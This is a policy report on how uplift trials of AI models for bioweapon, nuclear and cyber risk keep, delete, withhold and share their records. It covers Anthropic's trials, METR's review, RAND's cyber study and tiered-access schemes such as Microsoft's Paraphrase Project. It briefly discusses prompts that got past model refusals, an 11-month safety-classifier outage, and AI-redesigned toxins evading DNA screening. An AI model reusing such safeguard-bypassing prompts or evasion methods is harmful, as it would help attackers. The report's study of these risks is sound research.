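Overwriting is less dependable on solid-state drives, which move data around and can leave old copies in areas that ordinary software cannot reach. A research team also cannot shred a disk in Google's data centre, so the practical method for cloud storage is cryptographic erasure, in which the team destroys the encryption key instead of the file.

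If the team encrypted its files before uploading them, every backup contains only encrypted text. Destroying the last copy of the key makes all the backups unreadable at once, including ones the team has forgotten.

The method fails if anyone stored the file unencrypted first, or if a copy of the key survives. An analyst who opens a transcript may leave a readable temporary file on a laptop, and an IT department may copy the key in its routine backups. Key-management services can also delay destruction. Amazon's makes customers wait between seven and 30 days in case they change their minds. Destroying the key also does not stop a thief who has already copied both the key and the file from reading it.

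Giving each participant a separate key for each type of record would let the team destroy the videos and keep the transcripts, or erase one person's records if she withdraws. With a single key for the whole archive, the team could only destroy everything at once. A trial with 100 participants and four types of record would need 400 keys, which software can manage easily.

To check the deletion, the team first lists every copy, including the exports and backups in the baking example, and records how each was deleted, when and by whom. Someone who did not carry out the deletion should then try to restore a sample from backup and open it. If the restored files open, the team has missed a key.

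At the start of the trial, the team can also put a harmless marker, such as an invented phrase that appears nowhere else, in every record that contains text. After deletion, an administrator searches laptops, shared drives and mailboxes for the phrase. A match reveals a copy the team missed. Finding no match suggests that no copies remain but does not prove it, because an ordinary search cannot look inside videos or encrypted files.

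None of these checks works on a provider's servers. The team can ask the provider to confirm in writing that it deleted the records and to state whether any flagged chats or legal holds remain, but the team can't verify the answers.

### A sample schedule

The example schedule below does not come from any regulator or actual trial. It assumes that the last session is on June 30, 2027, and that the team publishes its results a year later.

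| Record | Destruction date | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on participants' devices | June 30, 2027 | Staff check before participants leave |
| Screen video and raw keystroke files | September 28, 2027 | Software has extracted timings and counts |
| Exports that combine chats with scores | June 30, 2028 | The team can rebuild them from separate files |
| Encrypted transcripts and redaction keys | June 30, 2031 | Allows three years for questions after publication |
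| Consent forms and ethics records | June 30, 2031, or later if a rule requires it | Outlasts the Common Rule minimum |
| Coded data and scores without hazardous text | June 30, 2038 | Lets others recheck the statistics |
| Log of what the team destroyed | June 30, 2038 | Explains why records are missing |

The team deletes the video first because it is the hardest record to redact and coders rarely need it. Keeping it for 90 days gives the team time to catch errors in the numbers its software extracted. A team with a federal grant should get its funder's written agreement before destroying video this early, because the three-year rule may cover the video.

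Keeping the transcripts for three years is a compromise. That is shorter than the six-year window for misconduct allegations, so a team with Public Health Service funding might prefer to keep them until 2034. If the chance of a break-in is 2% a year, the longer period would raise the total risk of theft since the last session from about 8% to about 13%. The extra risk may be worth it if the trial found a large effect that others dispute.

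When the retention date arrives, the team should destroy the records by default. Anyone who wants an extension should have to give a written reason and a new date. Otherwise the team will probably keep the files because nobody wants to be responsible for losing them. Destruction is irreversible, so two people should approve it each time, and one of them should first check for legal holds. A hold should stop destruction only for the records it covers.

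The table omits the AI company's logs because the team cannot set their deletion date. The consent form should list the deletion dates for the team's own records and tell participants that the AI company may keep its copy for longer, including under a court order.

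## Trials whose records stay with a developer or government

An AI company sometimes designs a trial, hires the participants, keeps all the records and uses the result to decide which safeguards its own model needs. Governments also sponsor this kind of testing, and the law can make the results secret. Outsiders then have to rely on whatever the sponsor publishes.

### Anthropic's planning and virology trials

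Anthropic publishes its trial results in system cards, which describe the testing and risks of each major model. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. It wanted tests with real people because a quiz measures only a model's knowledge, and it chose the internet as the comparison because that is the easiest alternative to get.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, summarises the design in *Human uplift trials* (2025). Each group had eight to ten people, who were hired through the companies SepalAI and Mercor and worked for up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, which had acquired Gryphon Scientific a year earlier, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute lists no uplift trials for six other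 developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 trial it evidently did not count.

In a trial with at most ten people per group, participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released Opus 4, its leading model, under stricter safeguards.

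In later trials, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The scoring rubric, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026), had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
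| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11 people, and its AI group scored 1.97 times as high. The other rows share a control group of only six. The biologists with Mythos Preview scored about 64%, compared with about 37% for that control group. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempts had two critical failures. Anthropic would have called the result notable if the Mythos group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

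With 12 people in one group and six in the other, the formula used earlier for OpenAI's trial gives a detectable difference of about 1.24 standard deviations. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the control group, so the measured gap must have been large. But significant results from small trials tend to be larger than the true effect, because a modest estimate would not have been significant.

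The comparison between models is even less reliable. People using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have given worse advice on this task, or its group may have had weaker biologists. Everyone had 16 working hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the others over three. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain the gap. The chats would show how many failures came from the model's advice and how many from participants ignoring it.

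Anthropic publishes the general nature of the task, the size of each group, the average results and the size of the rubric. It withholds the full task instructions, the content of the rubric, the finished protocols and the chat transcripts. It also does not name the people who graded the virology trial.

The rubric is probably the hardest of these records to do without. If a third of the critical failures were mistakes that a competent team would notice and fix in the lab, the Mythos group's average would fall from 4.3 to about 2.9, much closer to the level Anthropic considers notable. Virologists outside the company could judge whether this is so if they had the list of 18 failures. But the list would also help someone get the procedure right, so Anthropic has a good reason not to publish it.

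Anthropic also ran a trial in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Several external experts graded the plans and found none that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this trial, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed. They noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which suggests that they read at least some of the chats. An outsider with only the published summary cannot repeat the graders' estimate.

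Anthropic has also changed the standard its trials inform. Its threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover any model that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive. It revised the threshold in May 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic now writes that its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

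This change may well be sensible, since a threshold that a slightly better search engine could cross would not be much use. But the company changed the threshold after its models had arguably crossed the old one. Most of the evidence on whether a model saved experts some time or replaced them is in the transcripts.

One cleared virologist could check all of these transcripts in under five weeks. The 12 people with Mythos Preview worked for a total of 192 hours, and reading their chats should take less time than producing them did. The Active Site logs would take about 27 weeks.

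### Nuclear tests and classified answers

When a trial concerns nuclear weapons, even the developer may not see the records. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear risks. Anthropic stated in the Opus 4 system card that it does not publish the results and that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

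Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment somebody writes it down, even if no official has reviewed it. Only people with a suitable security clearance and a work-related need may see it, and only approved computer systems may store it.

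Classification would affect every part of an uplift trial. The participants, coders, statisticians and backup administrators might all need clearances. The NNSA could not send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers, and an outside laboratory could not keep the chats for a later check. Researchers in a biology trial can decide to redact a transcript and share it, but only the government can decide whether to release classified material.

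The law may also cover answers that a chatbot assembles from public sources. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer said he had used unclassified material. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the higher courts never settled what the law covers. Nobody seems to have tested how the law applies to a language model.

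The NNSA's control has one advantage over the arrangement in Anthropic's biology trials, because the company being judged does not choose the evidence. But the public learns almost nothing about the tests. No sample size or score is public, and it is unclear whether the agency compares people who have the model with people who don't, so its tests may not be uplift trials in the strict sense.

### RAND's cyber trial for the UK government

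Openness is easier to justify for cyberattack trials. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three chains of challenges, each leading participants through a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

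The differences in completed attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. AI helped mostly at the start, where it seemed to give novices the basic skills or motivation to continue.

If half of the participants were novices, each arm had only about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point gap would be around 20 points either way. The result would therefore be compatible with AI making a big difference to novices or no difference at all.

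Half of the participants with AI (roughly 39 people) had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (roughly 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The nearest figure from Zhang and colleagues, based on participants' written remarks about biology tasks, was 10.4%.

RAND's summary reports these results but doesn't specify which chat logs or screen recordings the researchers kept, what they withheld, or whether RAND or the institute owns the records. Whether anyone else can check the refusal counts depends on these details. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers develop shared tools for collecting and analysing uplift data, and that governments require developers to report on uplift.

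### When cyber records lose their danger

The trial's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using two Claude models available in April 2026. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge.

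This also means the original chat logs need less protection. By the test that Lewis and colleagues propose for biology, a transcript in which a 2025 chatbot partly helps a novice is no longer very hazardous, because it adds little for someone who can pay an AI agent to carry out the whole attack.

The institute may also have kept the logs private because they show how to solve the challenges. If the solutions were published, developers could train on them, and their models would then score well without being better at attacks. But this reason is weaker too once ordinary models solve every challenge, because the set is then no longer much use for measuring progress.

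Software flaws also differ from biological ones because a company can fix them. After it distributes a patch, instructions for exploiting the flaw no longer work on updated machines. A vaccine usually takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch, and it leaves some people unprotected.

In RAND's 2024 biological study, access to one model slightly lowered teams' scores and access to another slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND has to protect the teams' attack plans for as long as the biology in them still works, even though the models are long out of date.

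Cyber records remain hazardous after a patch is released, though, because many organisations install updates late or never. Sperisen and colleagues think that novices may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. Readers can also learn methods from the logs that apply to many flaws, such as how to move from one machine to the next. Prompts that got around a model's refusals may still work on its successors.

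Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target system. A detailed log might give an agent a similar head start. Researchers could therefore sort the records by flaw and release each group only after most affected systems have the patch. They would keep the general methods and the prompts for bypassing safeguards under separate review.

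Government sponsors have shared records like these before. The data sheet from IARPA (2025), a US intelligence research agency, describes an experiment in which 20 skilled attackers each spent two days on a simulated company network. Researchers can request the data, which take up 2.8 terabytes, or about 140 gigabytes per person, from a named contact. The experiment studied attackers' behaviour rather than AI uplift, but it shows that sponsors can share detailed attack records, at least when the network is simulated.

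### Reporting standards instead of records

When the records stay private, better reporting is the easiest substitute for access to them. The STREAM reporting standard lists the details a developer should publish so that others can interpret its chemical and biological tests. It focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can usually mark. It assesses the quality of the report, so a badly designed test could still get a good rating if the developer describes it fully.

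*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included some useful details that the others omitted, which weakens the argument that safety requires the omissions. If one company can publish a type of detail without causing harm, its competitors usually can too.

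The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts the research question and the general field of biology in a public tier and reserves more sensitive information for restricted tiers. The forum adds that the right tier may depend on the result. This makes sense for safety, since an alarming result can direct attackers to a promising method. But readers may then get a full account of the reassuring trials and only a short notice about the alarming ones.

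Government advice also supports some withholding. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to document their methods and uncertainty but to leave out details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined developers' biological tests and concluded that readers could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because benchmarks usually have example questions to look at. For other kinds of test, readers had too little information to know what a score meant. Uplift trials are among these other kinds. The advice above does not solve this problem, and none of these reporting schemes promises anyone the raw transcripts.

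### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that combines its evidence about all its models into an overall assessment of danger. Version 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires a full external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

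Neither condition depends much on biology. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could therefore decide that a model had crossed both of its biological thresholds, redact every detail of the uplift trials and still not have to call in a reviewer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the bar for "highly capable" very high. Anthropic's leaders and two oversight bodies decide whether the redactions are significant.

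One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also demand a review at any time. According to The Next Web, it had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report.

The terms are fairly strong when a review does happen. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They get the whole Risk Report, with redactions only where the law requires them or to protect the company's legal rights, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. They may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic does not promise them the records behind the report, so they may see only a summary of a trial.

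METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a pilot from early that year, is an example of an outside group seeing a developer's private records. It covers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic gave METR a private document with an internal review of the risk report, some monitoring results and the questions from a survey of 16 employees. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so the pilot did not test anyone's access to uplift transcripts.

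The survey shows why underlying records matter. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered Anthropic's statement inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

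METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on outside evidence and thought the report itself had not shown this. METR also received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had nudged employees toward reassuring answers, but it could not rule this out. If a reviewer can find an error in a survey of 16 people by asking about individual answers, there is probably more to find in a trial with hundreds of hours of chats.

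Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it requested no redactions. METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future. But while a veto exists, readers cannot know whether other reviews went unpublished.

Third-party evaluators who work inside a company might have better access to the records. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside the company can ask to see a file as soon as they have a doubt, instead of waiting for a finished report. This helps with uplift trials only if their access includes the trial archive, which no public terms seem to guarantee.

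| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Promise of raw uplift transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A fuller published account of the test | No |
| Review under Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report, almost unredacted, and some answers | No |
| METR's pilot review | Extra documents, survey questions and summaries | No, and biology was outside its scope |
| Embedded evaluators | Access from inside the company | None made public so far |

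### Who chooses the evidence

Anthropic's policy gives four main reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company's earlier *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly omits proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analysis that was still preliminary.

Public safety is a convincing reason to withhold the virology rubric and the chats, but a poor reason to withhold individual scores or a count of refusals. Protecting intellectual property serves the company, so readers should give that reason less weight when deciding whether to trust a safety claim.

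Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report and to aim to explain each one briefly. That helps, but it applies only to text removed from the report, so a transcript that was never included does not count as a redaction. In its review, METR found that the report had no specific redactions to assess but relied substantially on private evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

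The critics mainly object that the party being judged selects the evidence. Even an honest company that has to choose which of several graders, thresholds or examples to describe will often find the favourable choice reasonable. Anthropic's cautious verdict on Opus 4 is some evidence against a strong bias. The company has also disclosed embarrassing failures, but it still decides what people can check.

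The August 2026 Risk Report describes a fault that kept Anthropic's biological safety classifiers from running for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The fault also stopped the system from recording flagged messages, so Anthropic could investigate later only because it still had the raw transcripts.

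It searched them with Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 conversations does not rule out misuse in almost one in ten of the 378, or about 36. The group deserved more attention because, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have got hired to do this kind of testing. A small team could have read the other 348 conversations in a few days. An outside auditor who could choose the sample might have started with them, but outsiders have only the counts.

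## Sharing hazardous data with vetted researchers: the Paraphrase Project

Another option is controlled access, which means giving hazardous records only to outsiders whose identity and purpose have been checked. This lets other scientists test a finding without making the evidence public. In 2011 the US government promised to set up such a system for two influenza papers, but the plan collapsed within months.

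### The H5N1 papers

Late in 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both papers reported modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people.

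The board wanted the public to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but it did not want instructions published. On its advice, the government asked both journals to leave out the methods, though the request was not binding. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said it was working on a way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle, but only if the government built that system.

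In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system was impractical. One obstacle was US export-control law, which generally exempts research that anyone can read, but withholding part of a paper for security reasons can remove the exemption. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reports that these laws would have made it impossible to share the withheld data.

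The number of recipients was probably another obstacle. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating had a good claim to the details, as did flu researchers elsewhere, so the list could easily have included hundreds of people under dozens of governments. Somebody would have had to vet each of them and trust them not to forward a few pages of text. No organisation had that job, and two finished papers were already with the journals.

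Without a distribution system, the only choices were to publish the papers or to keep the details from everyone. The authors revised and clarified their papers, and the board met again in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific changes.

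The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and might help countries watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that American redactions would damage international cooperation on flu. The other six members thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, and that its benefits would come slowly because existing surveillance could not spot such strains in time. All 18 had the same manuscripts and could question the authors, but they still disagreed about whether one of the papers was dangerous. A committee that judges requests for uplift transcripts should expect similar disagreement.

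The Dutch government then used its export-control laws to delay Fouchier's revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the government relented.

NSABB urged the government to build a controlled-access system quickly, because it expected more findings that only some people should see. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that its recommendations had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports. He seems to have been right, since Microsoft researchers who faced a similar problem more than a decade later had to design their own system.

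### How the Paraphrase Project shares its data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that this software would no longer recognise it. Working only on computers, they used open-source tools to generate thousands of variants of a well-known toxin. Two large DNA companies tested the variants with their screening software, which did not flag them.

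The researchers kept the flaw confidential while they worked with the software's makers to fix it. In tests with four developers, the screening software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that after the developers updated their tools, each missed only a few percent. Wittmann, Horvitz and their partners published the work in *Science* in October 2025.

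Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell during the confidential phase. They considered anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours close enough to the problem to include. This rule is sensible because it is based on what the information would add to that person's abilities. It is less useful for deciding who may check the work later, since a good statistician may be unable to design a protein.

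The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about publication. Some urged full transparency so that researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the resulting compromise, in which the paper is public but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code.

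The team sorted this material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software pipelines. Software probably ranks highest because a working program can keep producing new sequences beyond those in any finite list.

Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The review is meant to admit only legitimate scientists doing relevant research, but Microsoft does not define "legitimate" or "relevant". Approved applicants sign a usage agreement with nondisclosure terms before receiving anything.

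Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment of undisclosed size to pay for permanent storage and review. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. The rules allow for declassification when the risk subsides, but Microsoft gives no date for this and no test for whether the risk has subsided.

This scheme had several advantages over the H5N1 plan. Most of the hazard was in separate files, so the paper made sense without them. Few people probably had a reason to apply, and no health ministry needed the data to prepare for an outbreak. The team also had about two years to prepare, and the journal accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. But Microsoft's description does not explain how the scheme deals with export control, which badly damaged the H5N1 plan in 2012.

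### Evidence on how well the scheme works

Microsoft published its description four days after the paper, too early to report how many people had applied. A follow-up study in July 2026 included no figures either. No one can tell whether the scheme works without the number of requests, approvals and refusals, and the time each decision took. A low number of approvals could mean that few people were interested, that the committee was strict or that the forms put people off.

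The follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested the updated software on harder cases and again directed requests for the supplementary data to IBBIS. This shows researchers reusing the approach, but 12 of the 13 authors had worked on the original project, so it provides little evidence about whether researchers outside the project can get access.

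The project also shows how controlled access can expand to cover harmless material. Wittmann and colleagues withhold all the supplementary data, which include test results for 5,505 sequences of concern and for 1,036 harmless sequences used as controls. A public table could omit the sequences and show only whether each tool flagged each one, which would let anyone recalculate the accuracy figures. Someone would first have to check that the pattern of failures would not help people evade screening, but the harmless controls, at least, should be considered separately.

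IBBIS's independence is another concern. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored both papers, and Microsoft pays for the service. IBBIS is still certainly more neutral than Microsoft would be, and AIChE describes it as a neutral third party. But if an applicant wanted the data because she suspected a mistake, a co-author's employer would run the process that decided her request. IBBIS could reduce this conflict by keeping co-authors out of those decisions and publishing its reasons for refusals.

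Some scientists object in principle to this kind of withholding. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) argue that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage people from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. They propose instead that companies that make DNA screen every order and keep a record of every sequence. They wrote before the IBBIS scheme existed, so they were not judging it.

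That argument is strong for protein designs, because a sequence on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein. It is weaker for uplift transcripts, because advice on why a procedure failed can help with steps that don't involve ordering DNA, so no supplier could notice.

Affiliation is also an imperfect test of trustworthiness. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and such a scientist would probably have passed a check of identity, employer and research purpose. Relying on affiliation can also exclude honest people who work alone or at little-known institutions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing access on both the risk of the tool and the type of access a user would get, and balancing security against equitable access. Under that approach, an unaffiliated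 researcher might quickly get a lower tier of access instead of waiting for a decision on full access.

### Why transcripts are harder to share

Sequence files are easy to divide, so whoever prepares one can assign each row to a tier or delete a column. Transcripts are harder to divide because a dangerous correction may appear in the middle of unrelated conversation. Redaction can remove some of these passages, but it misses others and can hide the evidence that AI helped.

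The alternative is to assign each conversation to a tier according to its most hazardous passage, but this restricts a lot of harmless text. If 5% of exchanges are hazardous and they are spread at random, a conversation of 20 exchanges has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of containing none. The other 64% of conversations would go into the restricted tier, even though 95% of all exchanges are harmless. In practice, hazardous exchanges probably cluster in certain tasks, so less harmless text would be restricted.

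Sorting by participant would be much worse. Participants in the AI arm of the Active Site trial sent around 850 prompts each on average. Even if only 1% of prompts were hazardous, almost everyone's file would be restricted.

Sorting by task is more promising, especially if, as in OpenAI's trial, the tasks do not combine into one route to a weapon. An archive could preserve that protection by giving each outside team the transcripts for only one task. Two teams could still pool their files, but only by breaking their agreements.

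Recipients also use the two kinds of data differently. A scientist can run a program on thousands of protein sequences without remembering any of them, but someone judging whether a chatbot's advice helped usually has to read it, and an agreement can't make that person forget it.

A newer worry is that a recipient could use the transcripts to train an AI model. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for biological training data because a model's capabilities are closely tied to the type of data it learns from. They focus on data such as sequences and structures, but their reasoning seems to apply to chat transcripts too. A set of real failures, each followed by the correction that worked, would be useful for teaching a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. An access agreement should therefore prohibit training AI models on the transcripts or pasting them into an outside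 company's chatbot.

#### Participants in the text

Unlike protein sequences, chat transcripts can reveal who a participant is. Over eight weeks, she may mention her degree, her other job, and the day she missed for a wedding. In a small trial, a few such details are enough to identify her, even if the file uses a pseudonym like "Wise Wolf". Among the ten long-term participants in the Scale AI trial, one remark about a film course might narrow the possibilities to a couple of people. Identifying a participant could do more than embarrass her, because the transcript also shows which hazardous skills she practised and how well she did.

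Archives of health and behavioural data already vet researchers before sharing sensitive data. ImmPort, a US repository of immunology studies, requires people who want its controlled datasets to verify their identity, get their research purpose approved and accept a data use agreement. Under its *Institutions* rules, Databrary, a library of research videos, limits restricted material to researchers whose institutions have formally authorised them. Those institutions must have or use an ethics board that meets standards equivalent to those in the US. NIH asks users of its controlled-access data to attest that their institution complies with a US federal computer-security standard. Users abroad who cannot attest to that standard can attest to an international equivalent.

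An uplift archive would need both privacy and biosecurity review, since a privacy board may not recognise a dangerous method and a panel of virologists may not notice that a participant is identifiable. Applicants would have to meet the combined requirements, and the computer-security standard alone might exclude a two-person nonprofit that is good at finding errors in AI studies.

#### Who has to agree

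The Paraphrase team used open-source tools and did not need participants' permission. An uplift trial may need permission from its participants and from the company whose model wrote half of the text. If the trial used an unreleased model, the company may consider the model's answers confidential.

Many consent forms promise that only the research team will see a participant's records. Breaking that promise would be wrong even if the transcripts were harmless, and asking participants for new consent a year later does not work well. Some will have moved or stopped answering emails, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

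If 10 of the 77 people in an AI arm asked dangerous off-topic questions, the true rate would be 13%. But if eight of those ten and seven of the other 67 refused to share their chats, the shared archive would cover 62 people, only two of whom asked such questions. An outside researcher would then find a rate of about 3%.

### What a trial must settle at the start

Sharing is much easier to arrange before the first session than after publication. NSABB similarly wrote in 2012 that researchers should identify and manage dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready.

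The consent form comes first. For research that the US Common Rule covers, the form already has to tell participants whether the team might strip identifiers from their information and use it in future studies without asking them again. A form for an uplift trial should go further and cover these points:

- which records outsiders may see, with chats, notes and screen video listed separately
- who may approve a request, and whether recipients may be in other countries
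- that someone might recognise the participant from what she wrote, even without her name
- when sharing will end, and that the team may be unable to recover copies it has already sent out if she withdraws.

The team also has to decide whether participants must agree to this to take part. An optional tick box is fairer to them, but it can produce the misleading archive in the example above. Requiring agreement avoids that gap, but some people will decline to join, and others may type more carefully because strangers might read their chats. For a trial with hazardous tasks, requiring agreement seems better, because participants already accept close supervision and because exposing them to the material brings less benefit if only the trial's own researchers can check it. If an ethics board insists that agreement be optional, the team can still compare how many people in each arm ticked the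 box.

#### Sorting records as participants make them

Researchers can give each task a default tier before the trial begins and have the study platform open a new chat for each task. A safety classifier that flags messages without blocking them can then move a conversation to a higher tier.

In a trial with 65,000 exchanges over 39 sessions, a classifier that flagged 2% would produce 1,300 flags, or about 33 per session. At a minute per flag, a cleared expert could review a session's flags in just over half an hour at the end of the day. Reviewing all the flags would take about 22 hours, compared with about 1,100 hours to read every exchange. The reviewer would learn who was in the AI arm, so she should have no part in scoring.

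The classifier will miss some passages, so the absence of a flag is not enough to make a chat public. Records should also start in the higher of two possible tiers, because a team can lower a restriction later but cannot recall a file it has released. A workable division for a biology trial might look like this:

| Tier | Records | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores without demographic details, refusal counts and coded behaviours | Anyone |
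| 2 | Redacted chats from low-hazard tasks, with no flags outstanding | Identified researchers who sign an agreement |
| 3 | Unredacted chats from one hazardous task | Applicants whom both a biosecurity panel and a privacy panel approve |
| 4 | Chats joined to expert scores, marking schemes, and jailbreaks that still work | Nobody receives a copy, though approved researchers might study the records in a secure research environment |

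Most statistical disputes need only the first tier. Someone who wants to know why participants failed a laboratory task could often work with the second. The committee would then have fewer requests to review and could spend longer on each.

#### Choosing and paying a steward

A steward is the organisation that holds the archive and decides on requests. It should not be the trial team or the model's developer, since both have an interest in the result. Before the trial starts, the steward needs legal advice on export control, because transcripts that only approved people can see may not qualify for the exemption that protects published research. The trial team also needs the developer's written permission to share the model's answers.

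The access agreement should allow recipients to publish criticism as long as they leave out hazardous details and participants' identities, and the steward should settle any dispute about what counts as hazardous. The agreement should also set a date for destroying every copy. If each of 50 recipients has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% over one year and about 22% over five.

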